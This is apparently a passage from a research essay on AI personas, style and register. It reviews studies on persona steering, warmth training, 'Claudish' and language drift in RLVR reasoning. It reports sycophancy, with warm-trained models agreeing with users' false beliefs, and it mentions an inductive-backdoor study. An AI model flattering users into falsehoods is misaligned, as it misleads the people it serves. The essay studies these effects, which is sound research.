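Lu and colleagues also tested steering in the opposite direction, away from the Assistant. They gave post-trained models roles that the models would normally play while still identifying as an AI, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" With moderate steering, Qwen stopped identifying itself as a language model. In the role of a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma tended to use software-like or mystical names, and Llama used human and non-human identities about equally.

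Strong steering away from the Assistant often produced theatrical, mystical prose. When told to be a judge, Gemma normally called itself "Judge LawBot", an AI. When steered, it replied, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". It describes itself as an object and denies being flesh and blood, which is about as non-human as a self-description can be. But the language is still human, because writers have given gavels and swords speeches like this in poems and plays for centuries.

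One possible reason for this voice is the choice of roles. The axis runs from the Assistant to the average role, and the roles included prophets, bards and wraiths. With more ordinary roles, such as bus drivers, and fewer like these, the far end might have sounded plainer. Anthropic suggests instead, in its account of the research, that the style may belong to role-playing in general.

Danilov and colleagues' results support that suggestion, although their personas were mostly mundane. They found two features that were active in most of the role-play and requested stories but in fewer than 8 per cent of ordinary Assistant replies. Strengthening these features made the writing more literary, and weakening them brought back the Assistant's manner. One was active in 23 per cent of ordinary replies to users who expressed stress, and in some emotional conversations the Assistant began to write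 theatrically, with stage directions. A model that leaves its usual manner seems to move towards fiction, even without any mention of ghosts.

### Could the method have found a non-human region?

Principal component analysis can find only the differences present in its data. Every role had an English name and description, and the questions included "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" A whale presumably has no view on this, so the model has to invent one that talks and has colleagues, and that whale may well sound like a hermit. Lu and colleagues also discarded replies that didn't recognisably express the role, so they would have excluded a hive whose replies were too strange to recognise.

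The steering test had a similar limitation. The model that judged the replies could label them human, non-human, mystical or one of a few other types, and it had instructions to label incoherent replies "nonsensical". It would probably have labelled a coherent but wholly unfamiliar way of speaking that way too.

The small number of directions is also weaker evidence than it looks that non-human roles are mixtures of human ones. Suppose there are 400 role vectors, all equally far from the average. A role that differed from the others in a direction of its own would contribute only 1/400, or 0.25 per cent, of the total spread. The directions that account for 70 per cent of the spread could easily leave it out, along with dozens of others like it. A better test would be to calculate the directions from human roles alone and then measure how much of the hive, whale and void vectors they account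 for. If they accounted for as much of these as of human roles left out of the calculation, the non-human roles would indeed be mixtures of human ones.

Even then, an unusual register might not show up. In ordinary chats, the role directions accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations, and Lu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to content and syntax. Dropping articles and pronouns is largely syntactic, so a telegraphic style could leave the persona nearly unchanged. Averaging over tokens also loses their order, so if a speaker used ordinary sentences but took turns as no person would, its role vector might look quite normal.

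Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably missed some dimensions of persona, and that treating the Assistant as a straight line is probably a simplification. *PersonaManifold* (2026) instead treats about 2,000 personas as points in a curved space. But its personas are descriptions such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician", and its questions come from personality questionnaires designed for people. Even if it maps human characters more accurately, it may not cover non-human ones any better.

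Sparse autoencoders are useful here because they learn features without being given names for them. Danilov and colleagues could not assign a clear effect to between 21 and 26 per cent of the features they selected. Some of these could represent something unfamiliar, though most are probably just hard to interpret. Their prompts also named four characters that any reader would recognise. A search for a non-human region would have to start from text that nobody had described in advance, such as messages in a code that two programs had developed between themselves. Researchers could then test whether the activations for those messages lie outside the range that human registers and roles produce.

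## Whether a change of register changes what the model says and does

A model's wording, self-description and choices can each change without the others. For example, a chat assistant given a cold, procedural manner will probably word its reply differently when a user insists on a wrong answer. If the user asks what it is like, it may also describe itself differently, perhaps as a system with no wish to please. Neither change shows whether it will stand by the right answer. A persona prompt that alters half of a model's layers could in principle affect its wording, self-description or choices.

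### Wording and the character it suggests

Readers infer a personality from wording, and so do models used in their place. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another model under 54 different prompts. Each prompt combined a personality setting (one of five traits or none), a role (chat partner, electronics salesperson or customer) and a style (emotional, rational or none). They generated 20 conversations per prompt in each language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each speaker's apparent personality.

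The table gives the estimated share of the variation in the English ratings that each part of the prompt accounts for on its own. The rest comes from combinations of the parts and from chance.

| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
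| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The style instruction affected conscientiousness and agreeableness far more than an instruction to have the trait did. When the prompt specified no trait, a rational style made the speaker seem more conscientious, less extraverted and less open. A machine-like manner would presumably have a similar effect, suggesting a careful, reserved person.

These ratings measure impressions, and a salesperson who sounds rational may recommend the same television as one who sounds emotional. A second rating model agreed closely with Gemini about neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but much less about agreeableness (0.50). Nagao and colleagues therefore treat the scores as estimates of how a speaker comes across.

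### Describing a trait and acting on it

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared what models say about themselves with what they do. They gave twelve post-trained models a persona made of words for agreeableness, then had them complete a standard personality questionnaire. To test sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, they asked each model about a moral dilemma, presented it again with a user's opposing view, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

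The researchers measured both effects by how well a score predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model had the agreeable persona were 37 to 81 times as high, depending on the persona's wording. When sycophancy was one standard deviation higher, the odds were 0.95 to 1.38 times as high. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control showed up clearly in the questionnaire but not in a card game that measures risk-taking.

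Part of this contrast was predictable. A model that has just been told it is kind and cooperative can simply repeat this when answering a questionnaire. Agreeableness is less closely tied to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma, since a kind person can disagree politely. The odds also measure how easily one can detect the persona, not how much the model's behaviour changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's self-description is a poor guide to its choices, but weaker evidence that personas don't affect those choices.

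Han and colleagues also found a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do, even without special personas. They tested whether models' self-reported traits correlated with their behaviour in the same direction as in people. Only about 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those matched the human direction, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Only a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters clearly beat chance, at 82 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o also scored above the small models, though not reliably above chance, so the gap may be narrower in the larger models released since.

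*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) offers some evidence of where a persona's influence stops. Models played 50 characters in a game of world conquest, similar to Risk, built for the study. A program picked each move at random, weighted by priorities that came from the model before the game, such as how much to favour attacking the strongest player. In one version, the model set these priorities directly. In the other, it answered a questionnaire in character, with items such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions", and a fixed table converted the answers into priorities.

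With the questionnaire, characters rated higher for strategic thinking tended to play the game better. In two runs with GPT-4o, the correlations between rating and skill were 0.49 and 0.40. In one run, a geopolitical strategist ranked first and a child laughing at a street performer ranked last. When GPT-4o set the priorities directly, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.05.

Personas changed decisions in this case, but largely because of the researchers' table. The model could say how a strategist would describe herself, and the table converted that description into play. When the model made the conversion itself, it gave the child and the strategist priorities whose success had little to do with their characters. This agrees with the questionnaire results of Han and colleagues, and suggests that a developer who wants a persona to affect decisions should state which decisions it implies.

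### Taking the persona away at the moment of choice

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, used a much richer setting to test whether a persona affects individual decisions. They took 40 stories, half English short stories and half scripts for Chinese short dramas, stopped each one 50 to 70 per cent of the way through, and had a model play the main characters from there. Each character had a persona with traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals, and no part of the system directed the plot. Six models from different companies each played all 40 stories.

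The researchers had the same model choose again without the persona at 3,846 points where a character had made a choice with consequences. The model still had the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far. A judge model placed both actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line by means such as force, theft or deception. It also decided which steps would suit the character, based on the persona and the situation but without seeing the action.

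The main results cover the 2,824 points whose characters passed repeated interviews about who they were. At about three-quarters of these points, the model's choice without the persona already suited the character. The persona changed the action to a different one that suited the character at 16 to 18 per cent of points for five of the models, and at 7 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Personas mattered most when they called for extreme behaviour. When a persona called for crossing a line, the model did so 80 per cent of the time with the persona and 66 per cent without it.

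Personas did change decisions, though not many. The method probably underestimates how many, because removing the persona leaves the story so far unchanged. If a character has spent ten scenes picking fights because of her persona, the model can read those scenes and have her pick another fight even without the persona. The figures therefore measure the persona's effect at the moment of choice but not its accumulated effect over the story. The method can also miss a change when two quite different acts fall on the same step.

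The characters' descriptions of themselves in interviews were again a poor guide to their actions. One character, Isolde Varne, has a persona that places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and received full marks. But at a point where her persona called for force, she backed down, as did the model without the persona. Across all characters, the interview score for traits had almost no relation to how often the persona changed a choice.

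The replayed stories also drifted in a common direction, becoming darker, quieter, less warm and less resolved than the originals. The central conflict was settled in 39 of the 40 originals, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts it and is engaged two years later, but in the replays by all six models she neither accepts nor refuses.

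Zhang and colleagues attribute the shared drift to the cautious defaults of the models that play the characters. The decisions give that view some support, since the choice made without a persona was weaker than the persona called for at one in six decision points and stronger at one in ten. However, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the story world in every replay. It determined who appeared in each scene and what followed from each action, so it may have caused some of the drift.

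### The story around the task

A persona also competes with the setting for influence over what the model does. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, wrote three investigation games with the same structure but different stories. The player investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers or a theft in a mansion. The player can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around, and can use each source only once per stage. Three models played all three games with ten personas, such as a "methodical" or a "social" learner, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

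The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the outbreak, read most in the computer fault and tested most in the mansion. Good play does not fully explain these habits, because more talking went with less success in the outbreak for two of the three models, as did more testing in the mansion.

The size of that ratio depends on what the researchers chose to compare. An outbreak story differs greatly from one about a jewel theft, while several of the personas are similar, such as one who reads carefully and verifies facts and another who seeks confirmation from several sources. Personas with more extreme habits would have explained more of the variation. Personas could still matter a great deal within a single story. In the outbreak game, a Llama model's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent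 depending on its persona.

The personas mostly failed to produce the same habits from one story to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas by their behaviour in one story was right 10.4 per cent of the time in another, barely better than guessing. The personas that stayed most consistent across stories tended to name an action. The social learner, for example, "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion", and talking is an available action in all three stories. When Wang and colleagues rewrote this persona in abstract terms, its consistency across stories fell from 0.22 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The new version includes the phrase "intersubjective knowledge construction", so it may also have failed because it is hard to understand. But a second persona also lost more than half of its consistency when it was rewritten in abstract terms.

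When the researchers directly told GPT-4o to devote at least 60 per cent of its actions to one type, that type increased in eight of nine cases, but the size of the increase still varied with the story.

### Training a model to be warm

Training changes a model's parameters, so it might have a larger effect than a prompt. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this for a warmer tone. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while keeping the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

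The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests, which covered facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, the researchers put the average increase at 7.4 percentage points, from earlier error rates of 4 to 35 per cent. That is below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

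Several simple explanations do not account for the increase. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were somewhat shorter, but the average increase fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This is the most useful control for the question of a machine register. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 percentage points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of conditions.

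An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the rewriting instructions. The cold instruction removes reassurance, encouragement, exclamation marks and the words "we", "us" and "together", but not "I". It ends with "Your goal is to transform only the style." According to this version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes introduced during the warm rewriting would therefore probably have survived into the cold replies too, but the cold models did not become less reliable.

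A system prompt asking for warmth had weaker and less consistent effects than training. When the user stated a wrong belief, it could still lower accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B. The researchers did not try a cold system prompt.

### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation that empathy makes models less accurate. Any further training on casual conversations might harm a model's answers to exam questions, because the two kinds of text are so different. To separate this effect from the effect of tone, they trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One copy of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm versions.

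The two studies share three tests of factual knowledge. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average. The figures for Shi and colleagues are averages over their three models.

| Test | Ibrahim and colleagues: warm replies | Shi and colleagues: warm replies | Shi and colleagues: original replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
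| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

In the newer study, training on the original replies reduced accuracy as much as training on warm ones. If that had also been true of the models in the older study, warmth would not explain their loss of accuracy. A small model that loses accuracy after warmth training may well be losing it because of the training data rather than the warmth, so the average loss of 7.4 points is not a safe estimate of the effect of warmth alone.

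But the cold control answers much of this objection for the three larger models, and Shi and colleagues do not address that control in their main argument. The cold models trained on the same conversations, so the shift in training data should have harmed them too, but it did little or no harm. The two smaller models had no cold control, and one of them, Llama 8B, also lost 8.6 points on a general knowledge test where the other warm models' scores did not suffer. General damage is a plausible explanation there. All three models in the newer study are about that size, and they trained on nearly ten times as many conversations.

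The tests also differ in how much room they leave for tone. Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in free text, where a friendly opening can lead to agreement. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where the model picks an option and has little opportunity to express warmth.

One result in the newer evidence suggests that warmth may make models less honest. Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the skills in their tests. Most of the losses with this data were small, which supports their view. But all three warm models became less honest, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. When the tone varied with the task instead, one model improved by 20 points and the others lost 8 and 6. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller changes could be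 chance. Also, no warm model did worse than its counterpart when both had trained on the general conversations.

The original claim holds only in a narrower form. In larger models, training on warm replies makes errors more likely than training on cold versions of the same replies, especially when a user is mistaken. Training on cold replies may itself reduce errors, and a neutral style may fall somewhere between the two. Neither study trained the larger models on the unaltered replies, which would settle this.

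Prompting models to be warmer had mixed effects on their accuracy in the newer study. GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent as the requested tone went from direct to extremely warm. Llama 8B's score on the same test rose from 39.0 to 64.6 per cent with a long prompt for warmth, perhaps because the detail in the prompt led it to reason in steps, but its score in medical reasoning halved.

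### Old names for birds

A change much narrower than a change of tone can also affect what a model says. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained a model to use nineteenth-century bird names that are now out of date. The model then often answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were still the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

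Training the model to use old names for birds also led it to answer like the kind of person who would use them. The training examples did not mention telegraphs, but someone who used those names probably lived when the telegraph was new. The content of the answers changed along with the wording, and some answers became false. This result concerns training, and doesn't show that a few old words in a prompt would have the same effect.

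It also weakens the assumption that one can change only the style of a reply, which the instructions for rewriting replies as warm or cold rely on. If people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of their result, along with human raters rewarding warmth over correctness.

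### What follows for a machine register

None of these studies compares the decisions of a machine persona, such as a robot or a ship's computer, with those of a human one. The closest example is one of the 50 characters in the board game, a government agency that plans land use. It came second in one run, but an agency consists of people. Any conclusion about a machine persona's choices is therefore an inference from evidence about human personas and tone.

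A prompt that only says "you are a robot" would most likely cause equally large changes in the model's wording and self-description, but only a small change in its choices. The model would say it has no wish to please, but might still give in when the user insists. The factory robot fits this expectation, because its internal features still showed the Assistant's habit of validating emotions. A robot persona may also imply a setting, such as a spaceship or a factory, and the investigation games suggest that the setting could affect decisions more than the persona does.

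Rules like Miller's differ in that several of them restrict acts as well as words. A model that obeys a ban on preferences cannot recommend the hash map, and one that may not apologise has to do something else after a mistake. These rules resemble the personas that specified an action and had a consistent effect across stories. They would probably change some conversational choices reliably, but only the ones they specify.

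Training on a cold style might also make a model more willing to contradict its user. That would be a real change in behaviour, but not clearly a non-human one, since many people are blunt and the cold replies still allowed "I". Training on program output, such as logs and error messages, would test a machine register more directly. The bird-name result suggests that a model trained this way might take on the character of a programmer, since programmers usually write such text.

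Researchers could test whether a machine persona has its own effect on behavior by giving one group of models the persona of a robot and another that of a terse engineer, with the same wording rules for both. They could then compare how often each group gives in to a mistaken user, asks for missing information or abandons a task. Similar rates would suggest that the robot persona affects these behaviors no differently from the engineer persona.

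Models can make unusual choices without using an unusual register. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five models play a game in which the player chooses which of six potions to learn to brew, and compared them with 175 people. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. One bored person might also keep repeating a recipe, but a whole group of people would be unlikely to do so. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the human participants' situation, including that they were university students, brought only limited improvement.

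## Unusual language that training produces unasked

Training gives language models habits of language that nobody asked for. No stereotype guided these habits, so they are a better place to look for language outside the human range than the changes produced by robot personas or lists of forbidden words. People who request those changes usually have an existing idea of machine speech in mind.

The distance that Nieth and colleagues calculated is a single number, so it shows that model texts differ from human ones but not how. Linguists can describe how they differ with an older method, which Biber published in 1988.

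### Placing a text on Biber's dimensions

In multidimensional analysis, a program counts features such as past-tense verbs, contractions and long words in a large and varied collection of texts. A statistical technique called factor analysis then finds the features that tend to occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories and rare in contracts, so they belong to the same dimension, which runs from narrative to non-narrative language. Biber found six such dimensions among the 67 features that Nieth and colleagues also used.

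The most important dimension for conversation runs from "involved" to "informational" language. Contractions, present-tense verbs and "you" are typical of the involved end, and nouns and long words of the informational end. A text's position on it is:

score = sum of standardised frequencies of involved features − sum of standardised frequencies of informational features

A feature's standardised frequency is how many standard deviations its frequency is above or below the average. Suppose a text's frequency of contractions is 1 standard deviation above average, "you" is 2 above and nouns are 1 below. If these were the only three features, the score would be 1 + 2 − (−1) = 4, which is on the involved side.

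The dimensions come from human texts, so the method places every model text among human registers, however odd the text is. Two oddities can also cancel out, so a text with far too many contractions and far too many nouns might score the same as an ordinary letter. The method is therefore good at showing which human register a model has moved towards, but poor at detecting language unlike any human register.

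### How post-training shifts style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used Biber's dimensions to compare 16 models, from OpenAI's early base model davinci-002 to Claude 4 Sonnet. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of British English and compared its continuations with the human authors'.

Most models moved towards the informational end, and all of them moved towards explicit reference, which means spelling out what a text refers to instead of relying on words such as "here" and "then". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, matched the human texts most closely. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. Davinci-002 also did well, especially on reference. The post-trained version of Llama failed badly on some texts, producing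 continuations with nearly identical scores on two dimensions, whatever the style of the original.

The prompts are another possible cause, besides post-training. The base models were only given text to continue, while the post-trained models were also told to keep the style and write at least five thousand words. Prompts clearly affect style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own under a short prompt.

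The size of the shifts is also easy to misread. The overall measure is in units of the standard error of the change between the two parts of a human text, and the worst models scored a little over 40. But a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, it is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so 40 standard errors would be two standard deviations. That is a large shift, but plenty of human texts differ by as much.

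Milička and colleagues cite a consensus that there is no single "AI language", since ChatGPT and Gemini, for instance, each have a recognisable style. They also found that most models drift in the same direction on several dimensions, so models can share some tendencies and still have distinct styles. Post-training may also reduce the variety of each model's language. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer, post-trained models use a smaller variety of grammatical constructions, and especially of words, than older models without such training, while articles in the *New York Times* changed little over the same period. Because the models also differed in age, post-training may not explain the whole difference.

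Spoken conversation seems to be particularly hard for models. Nieth and colleagues found that all seven models they tested were less involved than people in this register, and differed from the human texts many times more than they did in how-to articles. The models used longer words, more nouns made from verbs ("the cancellation of the trip") and more phrases like "the friend to whom I spoke", which few people say aloud. These features are all typical of formal writing, so a model that chats like this is probably using features of one human register in another. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually made little difference.

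The same explanation fits the results of *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with ChatGPT-3.5 texts on the same topics. The first comparison used 27 common function words, such as "the" and "that". On these words, the human essays were easy to tell from the Wikipedia entries. With one prompt, ChatGPT's essays and entries overlapped almost completely on the main axis of difference. With another, they separated more, but still less than the human texts did.

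ChatGPT also relied more on nouns than verbs. It used many adjectives before nouns and often joined phrases with "and", but used few adverbs, past-tense verbs or third-person pronouns. Dentella and colleagues suggest that people anchor language in tense and other complex parts of grammar, which may reflect a uniquely human mode of thought.

One early model and two kinds of text are limited evidence for that conclusion. People also write noun-heavy prose in encyclopedias, and ChatGPT's essays from the second prompt were very close to the human Wikipedia entries. Its own Wikipedia entries went further in the same direction, so it seems to have exaggerated a human register. There is better evidence that the texts are unusual as a collection, because ChatGPT varied its grammar less between essays and encyclopedia entries than people do.

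### Constructions that are hard to read

Users of more recent models complain instead that the text is hard to understand. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) investigated this with 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. The models chatted with a simulated user, fixed bugs in real code and wrote school essays. The researchers then counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading.

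One such construction is a noun used as a verb, as in "calendar it". Another is a verb that normally needs a living subject but has an inanimate one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." The counts also included stacks of at least three nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator", and clauses that leave out "that", such as "the job you hate". Another feature was a long gap between related words, such as the eight words between "guitar" and its verb in "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches". The last measure was the frequency of adjacent word pairs that never occur in a large collection of human text.

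None of these constructions is an error, and nearly everyone would say "the job you hate", but models and people differ in how often they use them. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs, and more rare word combinations, than people did. In chat, most of them also stacked more nouns, put related words farther apart and left "that" out of more clauses.

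The human texts for comparison were film subtitles for chat, posts from a question-and-answer site for coding, and good student essays. Subtitles are a poor match for some of the chats. For example, a model explaining savings accounts has to write "money market funds", a term that rarely appears in films.

Clark and colleagues partly avoided this problem with a second comparison. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. Most of the constructions became rarer, so the models had apparently used them where more ordinary wording would have said the same thing. Machine translation tends to flatten any style, which could have caused some of the drop. But translation had little effect on the small Llama models' text, so flattening is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

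The main weakness is that nobody tested readers. Their difficulty is inferred from earlier experiments that studied each construction separately, and the combined difficulty could be larger or smaller. An example from teaching makes it plausible that the difficulty is real. *When Students Write with AI* (2026), which examines AI-assisted papers by students of power electronics, quotes the phrase "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop". The AI system coined the phrase, which is not an engineering term, and readers must work out how the three nouns are related. It could mean that engineers test each requirement and then decide what to do, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

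### Whether training for correct answers is the cause

*Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) continues research that traces the overuse of particular words to training on human preferences. Clark and colleagues suspect that the dense constructions come from a different stage, the training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code. No human reads the output in that training, and limits on length may favour saying more in fewer words. Human raters tend to reward longer replies, which would not encourage compression. Results from three versions of Olmo 3 fit this idea. The constructions were more frequent in the version trained as an assistant than in the base model, and most frequent in the version trained to reason.

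To test the mechanism, researchers trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had two correct forms, usually one longer than the other, such as "I know that she left" and "I know she left". Some runs included a penalty for length. Without the penalty, and with nothing to keep the model close to its starting point, the model always chose the short form in some runs and never in others. With any penalty, in every run it chose the short form over 98 per cent of the time in sentences with an optional "that".

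As expected, the model learned to be brief when training rewarded brevity. More usefully, it also shortened phrases the training had not included, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". The effect carried over less well to unrelated constructions, appearing in only one of four. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but not that one did so in the frontier models, whose training the researchers could not examine.

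It also gives a clear example of language whose word frequencies differ from people's even though no single sentence is odd. People leave out "that" in some contexts and keep it in others, depending partly on how predictable the next words are, but these models almost never used "that".

### Claudish

Programmers call the densest variety "Claudish", the English of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of similar agents. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a Claudish-to-English translator, describes it in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. Typical expressions are "gated on", for something that depends on a condition, and "load-bearing", for a part that other parts rely on. Such terms come from technical fields, but Claude uses them more often and packs them into very concise statements.

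The first example below includes a translation from Deng's translator. The others come from the coding sessions that Clark and colleagues recorded with Claude models.

| Claudish | Plain English |
|---|---|
| "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." | Only owners can merge. |
| "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Every test of the program's behaviour failed on the original code. |
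| "The docstring promises they're skipped" | According to the notes in the code, the program skips them. |
| "covered str but forgot its sibling scalar-like type bytes" | The check handled text but not raw bytes, a similar type of data. |

Claudish can be longer than plain English. The first example has twice as many words as its translation, because it states the same rule twice. It is hard to read because it requires so much background, including what "gated" means and that "land" is programmers' slang for adding a change to shared code.

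The last two examples describe parts of a program as people, with one making promises and another forgetting its relatives. Programmers do this too, and often say that code "swallows" an error. But the recent models all used more animate verbs with inanimate subjects than the human texts did. Claudish can therefore have an unusual distribution of words while adding human-like cues. A docstring that makes a promise doesn't portray the model itself as human in the way that "I'm happy to help" does, though many readers will imagine a writer who likes metaphor. None of Miller's seven rules clearly forbids such metaphors, since the rules concern how the model presents itself. A prompt could therefore remove every "I" without removing the metaphors.

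One popular hypothesis is that Claudish comes from writing for other agents, which need no courtesy and can follow dense text more easily than people can. This would make it a case of audience design. The chats are some evidence against this, because similar constructions appeared when a model was advising a casual user on hobbies or savings, although habits from one setting could carry over to another. One could test the hypothesis by comparing a model's messages to a user with the notes it leaves for an agent that will continue its work. If the notes were no denser than the messages, the model would not be adjusting to its reader, though it might still have learned the habit from such notes.

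Some users now tell their agents to write in Simplified Technical English, the restricted language of aircraft manuals. Others have started to talk like the agents. Deng, for example, reports describing things as "byte-identical" in conversation. The range of human registers is therefore changing, and if enough programmers adopt Claudish, it will become an ordinary human register that originated in language models.

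### A style that developers can change

The style is already changing. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. In eight of these, the difference was clearly larger than sampling error. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that testers found the new models clearer than earlier versions.

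The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the change by giving models the same 900 questions without a system prompt. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) that Fable 5.2's replies were 43 per cent shorter than Fable 5.1's. Em dashes fell by 99 per cent, from 6.4 per reply to about one in every twenty replies. Ranked against other models, Fable fell from the 100th percentile to the 55th for information density and rose from the 36th to the 86th for giving the answer first.

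Yet the estimated chance that Fable 5.2 would seem more natural than its predecessor was only 25 per cent. Removing a conspicuous habit evidently doesn't make text sound more human, just as removing "I" doesn't. The dash has also become a poor sign of machine writing. 爱范儿 describes a study by the marketing company Graphite in which GPT-6 Astra used about 88 per cent fewer em dashes than human authors. Of nearly 13,000 words, phrases and structures that were more common in AI text, about 65 per cent were characteristic of a single family of models. This is further evidence that AI models don't all write in the same way, and some of these signs may disappear with the next version of a model.

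The model's replies are shorter, but its total output is still large. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model produced 275 million output tokens on the firm's main set of tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for similar models. At this setting, the model took almost four minutes to begin an answer. At its measured speed of 103 tokens per second, that is enough time for roughly 24,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer starts.

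### Language drift and its three theorems

Training puts little pressure on such reasoning to be readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines how far this lets a model's language move away from human usage. In the simple form of RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reward) that the paper analyses, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The wording of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. In supervised training, by contrast, the model learns from examples that include the reasoning.

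They define language drift as follows, for each prompt, and then average over prompts:

drift = sum over all possible responses of P × ln(P ÷ M)

A response here means the reasoning and the answer together. P is the probability that people would produce a given response, and M is the probability that the model would. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, compares P and M. It is 0 if the model matches people exactly, and it grows when the model rarely produces something that people often produce. Nobody can calculate P for all possible responses, but the theorems only require P to exist.

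The first theorem is that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. A model can assign an arbitrarily low probability to ordinary human reasoning without losing any reward, provided that it still answers correctly. The second is that drift under supervised training has a finite limit. In the mathematical model, every possible response has at least a tiny probability of being in the training data, so a language model that gave almost no probability to some human response would fit the data badly. The third is that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could achieve under RLVR.

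These are statements about what the training objectives allow. Sullivan and Koller point out that RLVR does not itself cause drift, and that a given supervised run could drift further than a given RLVR run. The finite limit may also be enormous, because it depends on the rarest responses in the training data, and any one page of text has a minute probability.

### Drift in plain English

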